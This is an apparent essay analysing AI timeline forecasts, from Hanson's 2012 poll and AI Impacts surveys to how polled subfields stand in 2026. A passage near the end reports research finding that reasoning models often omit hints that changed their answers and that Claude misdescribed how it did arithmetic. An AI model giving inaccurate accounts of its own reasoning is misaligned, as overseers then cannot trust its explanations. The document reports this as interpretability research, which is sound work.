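The median answer of 50% for hardware in 2016 was close to what someone should have answered if they believed that progress depended entirely on the logarithm of hardware prices. On a logarithmic scale, a fall by a factor of 5 is 54% of a fall by a factor of 20, so that person should have answered 46%. Someone who believed that progress rose in proportion to computing per dollar should have answered about 75%, as explained in the question.

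The question's wording may partly explain that. It offered 75% and 20% as sample answers, and 50% is a round number roughly halfway between them. It also included the phrase "half as far on a log scale", which someone reading quickly could have taken to mean "half as much progress".

If the answers are right, the dates that researchers' fractions imply depend on hardware continuing to improve. If hardware costs fell by only a factor of 5 per decade from now on, the median answer implies 50% less progress, which would double every linear forecast. Hanson's 372 years would become 744, and the 36 years from the whole 2016 sample would become 72.

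More recently, the speakers in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* discussed why the computing used to train leading models may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of that growth has come from longer training runs, which companies can't keep lengthening if they want to release products quickly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending projections to estimate the effect of slower growth. In its model, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person a month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. The delays are longer for harder tasks and for higher reliability.

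### Hanson's ladder

Xu noticed that Hanson sometimes seemed to measure progress by growth in inputs rather than in years. In his Overcoming Bias post about the age of ems, Hanson treated three centuries as twenty doublings of the world economy and wrote of "(logarithmic) steps" on a ladder of progress. On this view, human-level AI is twenty doublings away and would arrive sooner if the economy grew faster.

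This makes linear extrapolation more reasonable. If every doubling brings the same amount of progress and doublings come at regular intervals, progress is steady even though the inputs grow exponentially.

Hanson, however, counted doublings of the economy, while Xu and Shulman counted growth in computing. Twenty doublings make the economy about a million times larger, which is much less strange than 10⁵³ times as much computing. Hanson also expected hardware to improve more slowly relative to other technologies in the coming decades than it had before. If it does, the economy could double twenty times without computing getting anywhere near 10⁷⁶ operations.

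This reply creates a problem for Hanson's forecast. His respondents saw progress during two decades in which the economy doubled a little more than once while computing became hundreds of times cheaper. If future doublings of the economy bring much less new computing, they should also bring less progress in AI, because Hanson agreed that hardware was one of its causes. His forecast should then be even later than the poll implies.

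He had a separate reason for expecting exponential growth in computing power to have only a steady effect. In the Overcoming Bias post *Lognormal Jobs*, he imagined that computers can take over each kind of job once they reach a certain power, and that the power required varies enormously between jobs. If some jobs need a thousand times as much power as others, some a million times and some a billion, then computers take over another batch with each thousandfold improvement. Exponential growth in computing power would therefore automate jobs at a roughly steady pace.

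How suddenly computers take over jobs depends largely on how widely those jobs vary in the computing power they need. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, a reader argued that many jobs use a substantial part of the human brain, perhaps more than 5%, because seeing and moving alone use that much. Those jobs would all need between 5% and 100% of a brain's computing power, which is only a twentyfold range. At the old rate of tenfold growth every 7.7 years, computers would cross that range in ten years and take over most of the remaining jobs in a single burst.

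Hanson granted that automation could suddenly speed up if computers reached a cluster of jobs requiring close to the power of a human brain, but he guessed that most jobs use much less than a whole brain and that their requirements vary widely. Reviewing a book on automation for Reason, he pointed out that computer prices had fallen dramatically for seventy years while machines had displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. That is good evidence about the jobs computers had already taken over, but much weaker evidence about such a cluster, since displacement would look just as steady until computers reached it.

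### Which scale did the experts use?

The polls let respondents choose the scale, and the choice between a linear and a logarithmic one can change an answer greatly. Suppose that "human level" means doing tasks that take a person a month of work, about 10,000 minutes, and that software has gone from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks. It has then come 0.6% of the way on a linear scale and 44% on a logarithmic one.

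*10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale for this measure. It finds that ten times as much training computing goes with language models doing tasks about five times as long. At that rate, getting from an hour to a month would take a little over three more tenfold increases in computing. Later models also had better algorithms, so computing explains only part of the increase in task length.

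If Hanson's respondents already had something like a logarithmic scale in mind, then correcting their fractions for exponential growth would count the same growth twice. Several respondents saw no acceleration over the twenty years they described, which suggests that some of them did have such a scale in mind. Computing power grew roughly a thousandfold in that time, so on a scale proportional to computing power, the second decade would have brought about 32 times as much progress as the first, and respondents would have noticed the difference.

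A simple logarithmic scale of computing doesn't fit the researchers' answers either. On Xu and Shulman's trends, computing grows by 2.9 tenfold increases in twenty years. If that is 5% of the way to human-level AI, the whole distance is 58 tenfold increases, but GPT-3 is only 18 tenfold increases below Cotra's figure for evolution. Someone in 2020 who used this scale and accepted her figure as an upper bound would have had to report at least 14% for the previous twenty years.

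So either something other than computing was holding these fields back, or later tenfold increases in computing power bring more progress than earlier ones. Xu and Shulman chose the second explanation. They expected experts' impressions of progress to be "end-loaded", with most of the apparent distance covered during the last few orders of magnitude of growth. This would also fit the acceleration most respondents reported in 2016.

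Their main evidence was the chimpanzee, which appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time had passed and, in Xu's account, after more than 90% of the growth in brain size. (The second figure must be on a logarithmic scale, since a chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a person's.) But an expert who saw an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities would probably put it well short of 90% of the way to human level, even though little of the work would remain.

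Hanson interpreted the same comparison differently. He told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same architecture, and that people without culture aren't much more capable than chimpanzees. In his view, several modest improvements, such as better imitation and finer control of the hands and mouth, took humans past a threshold beyond which they could accumulate knowledge over generations, and that accumulation produced most of the difference in achievement.

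This weakens the idea that a slightly bigger brain is enough to produce human abilities. The problem for linear extrapolation remains, because a few modest improvements still led to an enormous change in what the species could do. And a language model trains on what people have already written, so it doesn't have to wait for culture to build up over generations.

A reader of the Alignment Newsletter suggested that progress might look slow until late because many tasks need several abilities at once, and a serious weakness in any one of them ruins the result. If a task needs five independent skills and software gets each right half the time, the software completes the task in 3% of attempts. At 80% per skill it succeeds in 33%, and at 95% in 77%. An expert who judged the field by completed tasks would therefore see almost no progress while each skill improved from 0 to 50%.

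Counting the abilities themselves is one way around this. In the podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, co-founders of the AI company Mechanize, agreed that extrapolating the share of the economy that AI has automated would give a wait of centuries, and rejected that method. They preferred to ask how many core abilities AI needs to have a very broad economic effect, and how many it had gained in the past ten or fifteen years. This is still Hanson's method of extrapolating from the past, but it measures progress in abilities gained. It avoids the choice between linear and logarithmic scales only if the missing abilities are about as hard to achieve as those already gained.

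## The 2022 and 2023 surveys

AI Impacts asked researchers the fraction questions again in 2022 and 2023. In 2022 it contacted about 4,300 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, and 738 replied (17%). The 2023 survey, described in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2023), went to researchers who had published at six venues and drew 2,778 replies (15%). Two of the new venues, AAAI and IJCAI, cover AI as a whole, so the 2023 sample could include people from areas that Hanson had polled and the 2016 survey had missed.

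Far fewer than 2,778 people gave a progress fraction, because each person saw only some of the questions. Grace and colleagues left the dates implied by the fractions out of their January 2024 preprint. The version published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025 includes them, but only for the 2023 survey.

### Three forecasts from one survey

| 2023 question | Years from 2023 | Date |
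|---|---|---|
| Progress fraction, extrapolated linearly (median) | 19 | 2042 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 24 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 93 | 2116 |

Grace and colleagues call the first two results "not vastly different". Researchers' estimates of past progress in their own areas implied nearly the same date as direct forecasts of HLMI, and both dates were about 70 years earlier than the one for FAOL. Hanson had distrusted the HLMI date because the FAOL date was so much later, but in this sample the estimates of past progress support the HLMI date.

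As in 2016, how close the match is depends on the version of the HLMI question. People who named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. The 24-year figure combines the two groups.

Some analysts, including Tom Adamczewski in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, also recommend pooling the answers about tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL). The pooled date must fall between 2047 and 2116, so the forecast based on researchers' estimates of progress in their subfields would be the earliest.

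### Time remaining or total time?

The formula that Grace and colleagues print gives the time for the whole distance, including the years already worked. AI Impacts subtracted those years when it analyzed the 2016 answers, but Grace and colleagues don't mention doing so. However, they compare their figure of 19 years directly with forecasts that start in 2023, which makes sense only if they subtracted the years already worked.

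The figure of 19 years fits either reading. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years. Over five years, progress of 20% implies 25 years in total and 20 remaining, while 25% implies 20 in total and 15 remaining. Both percentages are natural round answers, and 19 is close to the 20 years remaining in the first case and to the 20 years in total in the second.

If Grace and colleagues left the subtraction out, the median wait was about 14 years, which puts the date at about 2037. The HLMI forecast would then be ten years later than the fractions imply, instead of five. This difference is noticeable but small compared with the gap to FAOL. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone could check this by recalculating the median.

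Their handling of extreme answers matters less. They removed three answers below 0% or above 100%, and replaced three zeros with a tiny positive number so they could divide by it. For someone with five years in the area, that number gives a total of about 500 billion years, but three such answers barely change the median.

### How the forecasts moved

| Survey | Date implied by the fractions | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
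|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2056 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | No figure given | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2042 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2023, the date implied by the fractions and the HLMI date both moved 14 years earlier. The wait implied by the fractions shrank from 40 years in 2016 to 19 in 2023, or to about 14 if the published figure is a total. With steady progress, it would have shrunk only to 33.

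If respondents tend to give similar fractions whatever the period, that would explain much of the tenure effect in 2016, but it wouldn't explain the drop to 19 years either. Median tenure fell from six years to five. If the typical fraction had stayed at roughly 13%, the shorter tenure would have cut the wait to about 33 years, the same as under steady progress. A wait of 19 years requires a typical fraction of about 21%. So researchers in 2023 reported more progress over a slightly shorter period than those in 2016 did.

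Exponential growth would produce a drop like this. The fall from 40 years to 19 fits ability growing by about 6% a year, which would bring the median area to human level around 2034. (If the 19 should be 14, growth is about 9% a year and the date is about 2031.) This is an illustration more than a forecast, because two surveys aren't enough to test a curve with two adjustable numbers. A survey in 2026 could begin to test it. The implied wait would now be 16 years if progress has been steady since 2023, and 13 years if ability has grown by 6% a year.

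Researchers may also have become more excited about AI. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A typical area's five-year record can't change much in fourteen months unless those months were extraordinary. The fractions from 2022 would therefore help test this explanation. If they already implied a wait of around 20 years, researchers had noticed the progress before they changed their dates. If they still implied more than 30, the fractions probably changed with researchers' mood, as the dates did.

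The answers about acceleration don't help much in choosing between these explanations:

| Survey | Faster in the second half of their time in the area | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

In every survey, a majority reported that progress had been faster recently. Researchers would report this if progress kept accelerating, but they might also report it if they remember recent advances better than older ones. The share was somewhat lower in 2023 than in 2016, even though the typical respondent's later half ran from about spring 2021 to autumn 2023 and so included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues accept the reports as accurate and conclude that 19 years is probably too long.

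### From subfields to human-level AI

The 19-year figure is a forecast for the median respondent's own area. Turning it into a forecast for human-level AI requires deciding which areas matter and how many of them must reach human level. Grace and colleagues accept that no particular share of areas is the right one, because the areas mix tasks and methods. The tasks presumably don't cover everything people do, and human-level AI presumably won't need all the methods.

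Suppose seven researchers each work in a different area. Three of the areas are tasks, which will reach human level in 10, 20 and 90 years at the present pace. The other four are methods, which will take 15, 60, 150 and 300 years. The median of all seven is 60 years.

If the method that is 15 years away turns out to work for every task, human-level AI arrives in 15 years, because that method also speeds up the slowest task and makes the others unnecessary. If no method is that general, human-level AI will take at least 90 years, the estimate for the slowest task, and longer if there are hard tasks that none of the seven study. The median of 60 years is wrong in both cases, and it is the estimate for a method that may never matter.

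The median also gives more weight to areas with more respondents. If 60 of 100 respondents work on language models and expect human-level ability in 10 years, while the other 40 work in 40 separate areas that are each 100 years away, the median forecast is 10 years even though 40 of the 41 areas are 100 years away. Researchers tend to move into areas where progress is fast, so a survey of recent authors will lean toward early dates. Those dates could still be the better forecast if most researchers have chosen the one method that works.

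The 2023 survey also asked about 39 specific tasks, and the answers show how much the required share matters. Respondents gave 33 of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. The slowest were:

| Task | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| Installing the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 |
| Researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Proving theorems that a top mathematics journal would publish | 22 |
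| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 27 |

Using the median task as the threshold for human-level AI gives a forecast of less than ten years, while requiring all 39 tasks gives 27 years or more. The HLMI forecast of 24 years contradicts the second figure, because HLMI means that machines can do every task, including the mathematics. Respondents to the HLMI question may have been picturing machines that do nearly everything.

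Grace and colleagues assume only that the typical area will not reach human level far earlier or far later than AI in general, so the fractions are a check on the direct dates. The direct date for HLMI passes because it is only five years from the date the fractions imply, but the gap for FAOL is 74 years, which fails the check. Some of that gap is legitimate, since full automation can't happen until the slowest occupation is automated.

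### Tenure in 2023

In the 2016 projections, the median wait from 2020 was about six times as long for people with at least twenty years of tenure as for those with less than ten. Grace and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for 2023, but they compared the direct HLMI forecasts of four groups with different levels of experience and found no significant effect of time in the field.

The groups had between 36 and 65 people, so the comparison could have missed a difference of a few years, but probably not one as large as the sixfold difference in the 2016 projections. Long experience seems to change the dates that researchers' fractions imply much more than the dates they give directly.

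As in 2016, this makes the extrapolated date sensitive to who replied. An answer of 20% to 25%, typical for someone with five years in an area, implies a wait of 60 to 80 years if the respondent has worked in the area for twenty. Authors with more than 1,000 citations, who usually have long careers, were only 69% as likely to respond as the people contacted overall.

The median answer in Hanson's poll was 5% in twenty years, or 1.25% per five years. The typical respondent in 2023 reported 16 to 20 times that pace. Some of the difference must reflect real progress since 2012, and some the different mix of areas, but it would probably have been much smaller if the 2023 survey had asked about a fixed period of twenty years.

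Two sets of answers in the surveys could separate habit from progress. The four tenure groups include 208 people who gave an HLMI forecast. They probably also gave progress fractions, because the question about time in the area was in the same set as the progress question. An analyst could compare each person's forecast date with the date their fraction implies.

The other set comes from 2022, when AI Impacts invited everyone who had completed the 2016 survey to answer the same questions again. A researcher who had worked in an area for six years in 2016 and reported 13% would have worked in it for twelve by 2022. If progress had been steady, the new answer would be 26%. Another answer of about 13% would suggest that people don't adjust for the length of the period, and 40% would suggest real acceleration. Grace and colleagues don't report either comparison.

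### Since 2023

In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ* that she had led AI Impacts' fourth survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. She had given a similar answer three months earlier in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* The surveys use almost the same questions every year, so the fourth one probably repeated the fraction questions. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still lists the 2023 survey as the latest of its kind, so the 19-year projection appears to be the newest published result from progress fractions.

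When the 2024 answers appear, they may not help much in judging the pace of progress, because the implied wait would be 18 years with steady progress and 17 years with growth of 6% a year.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent, direct forecasts, collected between April 20 and May 11, 2026, from a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The panel forecast when a commercially available system would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

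Those dates apply only if most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median member of each group gave this an 80% chance. Allowing for the other 20% makes the forecast later. With an 80% chance of agreement, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. The experts' upper quartile was 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% at roughly 2057.

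That is ten years later than the date for HLMI in the 2023 survey, although the milestone is easier in some ways. It leaves out physical work, allows a higher cost and requires only nine tenths of the tasks. But the system must beat very good professionals and be on sale, whereas HLMI only has to be feasible. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, not just AI scientists. Because the milestones and panels differ, the later date is not evidence that machine-learning researchers have become more cautious since 2023.

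The same panel may have been too cautious about the near future. It forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. AI had therefore made more than four-fifths of the expected gain with over seven months left in the year.

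Other forecasters give much earlier dates. Grace and colleagues note that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. These participants were volunteers interested in AI forecasting, and their milestone leaves out physical work.

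That group's forecasts for AI benchmarks in 2025 turned out about right, but this gives little support to its early date for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 progress about as well as those who expected it later. People can agree on what AI will do next year and still disagree by decades about how much longer human-level AI will take.

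## How the polled subfields stand in 2026

Hanson's poll is now old enough to check. Suppose a field covered a fraction *f* of the distance in the twenty years before a respondent answered, and has kept the same pace for *t* years since. It should now have covered *f* × (20 + *t*)/20. For December 2026 this gives:

| Area | Progress in twenty years | Share covered by now at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
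| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% |
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | Under 1% | Under 1.6% |
| Explanations that people can understand (Husfeldt, 2017) | Under 0.5% | Under 0.7% |

No test measures these shares directly, because each respondent used their own unstated scale. We can still ask whether today's systems suggest that a field has covered a third of the distance to human ability or a hundredth.

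### Describing short videos

The video program that impressed Hanson in 2012 has the clearest baseline, because its makers published test results. Barbu, Bridge and colleagues (2012), in *Video In Sentences Out*, gave it a vocabulary of 118 words, 48 of them verbs. The program detected objects in each frame, tracked them through the clip, matched their movements to a verb and built a sentence around it. The test clips averaged 14.5 seconds and came from a collection that DARPA, the American military's research agency, had produced for this kind of work. The collection's events involved about 70 kinds of object, but the program could reliably detect only 25.

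Judges found 26.7% of the program's sentences about videos true, and 7.9% of the sentences described something important. If programs could not describe any videos in 1992, steady progress would have raised those shares to about 46% and 14% by 2026.

General-purpose models now describe videos on almost any subject without a fixed vocabulary. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos lasting from 11 seconds to an hour. This score isn't comparable with 26.7%, because the questions contain hints about what to look for and guessing among four answers gets 25%. But the 2012 program could not have attempted most of the questions.

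Models had more trouble with fine details of movement. In *A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs*, Krojer and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of nearly identical videos for which the same question had different answers. A model got credit only if it answered correctly for both videos. People scored 92.9% and the best open model scored 40.2%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had come 22% of the way from guessing to human accuracy. Barbu and colleagues criticized a similar weakness in 2012, when some programs recognized diving by the blue of the pool.

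Even so, this area has advanced much faster than the linear forecast. The old program was limited mainly by its small vocabulary and the few kinds of object it could handle, and both limits are largely gone.

### Language

Cardie's answer implies that language processing is a third of the way to human level, and Kautz's implies less than a sixth. Conversation is one way to test these estimates. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then decide which was human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, people judged it to be the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they did so 36% of the time.

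Five minutes of small talk is a narrow test that a program can pass by being charming. Deeper question answering, which Norvig in 2014 thought still had far to go, is a harder test. Language models now answer questions in medicine, law and programming without being prepared for each one, but they still state falsehoods as fact. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) lists this problem, called hallucination, and long-term planning among those that persisted in April 2026.

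These models know a great deal but often invent sources. That combination would be strange in a person, so it isn't obvious what percentage to give it. Still, a field 15% of the way to human level should not produce programs that people mistake for humans. Even Cardie's 33%, the highest figure in the table, looks much too low.

### Analogical reasoning

Mitchell's 5% estimate was for her own specialty, the ability to see that two situations share a pattern. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-3 and university students the same puzzles. One set, modelled on a standard intelligence test, used grids of digits with the last cell missing. GPT-3 solved about 80% of them, while the students averaged just under 60%. OpenAI released GPT-3 eight years after Mitchell's estimate and had not trained it specifically for such puzzles.

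Mitchell has spent much of the time since then testing whether results like this show the ability they appear to show. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), she and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "If *abcd* becomes *abce*, what should *ijkl* become?" They then shuffled the alphabet, showed the new order and asked the same kind of question. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply, which suggests that the models had relied partly on familiarity with the ordinary alphabet.

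Webb and his colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models do badly for other reasons. GPT-4 did well on the puzzles when it could write and run code to do the counting. This is a persuasive explanation of what went wrong, but people can count to four without a computer.

*Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) tested models on puzzles in which the solver works out how one colored grid turns into another. The models also had to state the rule they used, which helps show whether they got the right answers for good reasons. When the grids were given as text, the best models were as accurate as people, but models more often than people named a surface feature that happened to work instead of the idea the puzzle was about. When the grids were given as images,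 the models' accuracy dropped sharply.

How far the field has come therefore depends on what counts as analogical reasoning. Models had reached human level by 2025 if correct answers to written puzzles are enough, but not if the solver must also find the intended idea in a picture. MIT FutureTech also lists forms of abstract reasoning that people find easy among the weaknesses that remained in April 2026. By either standard, the field has come more than 8.5% of the way.

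### Robotic grasping

Five years after Dollar gave his estimate of under 1%, *Learning ambidextrous robot grasping policies* (Mahler et al., 2019) described a robot that emptied bins of up to 25 unfamiliar objects. It succeeded in more than 95% of attempts and made over 300 successful picks an hour, compared with roughly 400 to 600 for a person.

In 2025 Amazon introduced Vulcan, a warehouse robot with a sense of touch. The company said Vulcan could pick and stow about 75% of the kinds of items in its warehouses, about as fast as its employees. When Vulcan can't handle an item, it signals a person for help.

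Hanson recorded Dollar's subfield as "robotic grasping manipulation", which covers more than picking things up. Robots remain much worse than people at tasks such as buttoning a shirt, finding a key in a pocket by touch, or peeling a sticker off a plum. In November 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel summarized a debate that included Ege Erdil, the co-founder of Mechanize, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. According to Patel, Erdil expects robots in 2027 to do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

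The linear forecast of under 1.6% is far too low for warehouse picking, since a robot handles three-quarters of the items in a warehouse. The case against the forecast is weaker if it covers everything a human hand can do. Someone who gives most of the weight to fine manipulation could still defend a small percentage, although a figure below 2% gives very little credit for what the warehouse robot can do.

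### Explanations that people can understand

Hanson recorded Husfeldt's field as "human understandable explanation", which could mean two abilities. One is explaining a subject, such as why a bridge fell or how a proof works. Language models routinely do this for people at every level of education, so a forecast of under 0.7% is plainly wrong for this ability.

The other is explaining how a program reached its own conclusion. When a program rejects a loan application, the applicant wants the actual reason, and a clear but false one is no use. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

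Researchers can also look inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features led Claude to a particular answer. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude instead described the standard method of carrying the one. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

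People are not very good at explaining their own decisions, so human level is a fairly low standard here. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that could not have been the real ones. In one, shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to pick the pair on the right and said they chose it for its quality. Programs may therefore be closer than the 25% suggests to matching what people can truthfully report about themselves. The field still has a long way to go before programs' explanations are good enough to check their decisions, and nobody has a scale for measuring how far.

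AI has progressed far faster in describing videos, handling language and solving analogies than the researchers' estimates implied. Fine manipulation and getting programs to explain their own decisions truthfully are the two polled areas where progress has arguably still been slow.

### Which tasks come next

The fractions were more useful for ranking the fields than for predicting when they would reach human-level ability. Of the areas in the table, language had the highest fractions and has probably come closest to human ability. Grasping and explanation had the lowest, and each still includes a large unsolved part. With so few areas this could be luck, but respondents seem to have known which problems were hard, even though they misjudged how quickly the others would be solved.

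That is a partial defense against a criticism from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) uses Hanson's poll as an example of forecasting from past abilities and their rate of change. He accepts that this method often works for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level, but he thinks it fails for tasks AI can't yet do at all, because forecasters then imagine a somewhat better version of the systems they know.

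His best evidence is a table of what AI could do, which the AI researcher Andrew Ng published in Harvard Business Review in 2016. It omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, the abilities people noticed most by 2025. The economists Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013. They argued that what computers could do depended on whether programmers could write rules for every contingency. Large language models then learned many tasks that nobody had written rules for.

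The criticism doesn't fully apply to Hanson's poll. His respondents weren't predicting which tasks would come next, and several of them worked on the abilities missing from Ng's table. Kautz and Cardie did consider language, and the error was in the pace Hanson extrapolated from their answers. But a fraction is least informative when it is near zero. An estimate under 1% could describe a field that is centuries from success or one that is missing a single method.

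Erdil would start from the human brain instead. He estimates that it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ over the first thirty years of life, and that evolution could have used at most 10⁴⁵ operations to find its design. AI developers already have enough computing power to match a brain's lifetime of operations, and enough data for most tasks, so all they lack is a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that each tenfold increase in the computation used to search for that algorithm is equally likely to find it.

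Researchers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations by 2025, and he expected that total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. If the total was already 10³⁰, three of the fifteen remaining tenfold steps would be complete by then, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halved this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then said the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

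Like a progress fraction, Erdil's method divides a distance into equal steps and counts how many are left, so the answer depends on where the distance starts and ends. Starting at 10²⁶ lowers the 20% to 16%. Starting at 10³⁰ and ending at 10⁴¹, Cotra's lower figure for evolution, raises it to 27%. The method's advantage is that it gives a reason for the endpoint, which a researcher's impression of human level does not.

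He also expects AI to overtake people at scientific reasoning before it matches their manual skill, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving but very little time to refine science. The state of the polled fields fits this order well. By November 2026, according to Patel, his median date for full automation was 2040. He also gave a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

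### What the people polled have said since

None of Hanson's respondents seems to have published a new percentage, but several have written about how far AI has come. Norvig has moved furthest toward the view that human-level AI has arrived. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas argued that language models had the most important part of general intelligence because they could follow instructions to do new tasks in many subjects and languages. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but could in principle run any program.

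A system can be general without reaching human level. ENIAC was general, but it was useless for most of what computers do today. Norvig and Agüera y Arcas acknowledged many flaws in the models they called general, so their claim doesn't mean that the distance to human level in Hanson's question had shrunk to zero.

Mitchell has come to doubt that progress toward human-level AI can be measured as a single distance. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she called it a fallacy to treat narrow successes as steps along a continuum toward general intelligence. She borrowed a comparison from Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire: the first monkey to climb a tree was not making progress toward landing on the moon. If she is right, her 5% did not measure progress toward human-level AI, and a higher figure would not have either.

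Shanahan had estimated 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how to store facts so that a program can reason with them. Language models now absorb an enormous number of facts from text, mostly without the formal structures that the field's researchers designed. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan warned against saying that such a model "knows" things in the ordinary sense, because at bottom it predicts which words are likely to come next. Programs can now answer the questions that knowledge representation was meant to help them answer, but Shanahan, an expert in the field, doubts that they have solved the problem.

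Rossi chaired a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence on the future of the field, and Kautz was a member. The panel's 2025 report includes a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. They were judging a method rather than predicting a date, and Rossi and Kautz may not share that view. The result still shows that, eight years after the last answer in Hanson's poll, many researchers outside the leading companies thought something important was missing.

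### Hanson's own forecasts since 2022

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were making news, Hanson still put his median date for human-level AI at roughly 2150. That is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his poll. A poll taken in 2012 would give 2150 only if the typical answer were about 13% instead of 5%. Hanson was also "pretty sure" that human-level AI wouldn't come within thirty years and offered to bet on it.

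He didn't mention the poll in that answer. He repeated his argument from past booms, recalling that impressive demonstrations in 1983 had persuaded him to leave physics for AI. He also proposed tracking AI's share of payments. People spend far more on human workers than on machines, more on machines than on computers, and more on computers than on AI, whose share had been rising very slowly. He thought it would be time to worry about displacement once that share was high.

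Income is harder to fake than a demonstration, but it lags behind technical progress. A system earns nothing from a job until it does the work well enough for someone to pay for it, and employers then take time to adopt it. AI's share of income could therefore stay tiny through most of the research that leads to human-level AI.

In about 2023 he added a reason to expect delay. *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink once population does, perhaps thirty years from now. If an economy doubles every *D* years while growing and halves every *H* years while shrinking, its total output during the decline equals the output of *D* × log₂(1 + *H*/*D*) more years of growth. With a doubling time of 24 years and a halving time of 60, that is 43 years. Adding the first thirty gives about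 73 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last centuries. Other birth rates give between 58 and 92 years.

Hanson thought it would be "quite a challenge" to reach human-level AI by that deadline. His median estimate was 2150, then about 127 years away, so if progress depends on innovation rather than the passage of time, AI would probably miss the deadline and not arrive until population recovered. The argument depends heavily on how long AI takes at the present rate of innovation. Hanson recognized that if it takes thirty years, the pause never matters, because machines would replace the missing workers.

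He was also not very worried about chatbots. The LessWrong thread *I don't get it, seriously I do not understand* quotes him as calling them "especially unlike" the systems that worry people, which improve themselves, have broad abilities and act on hidden intentions.

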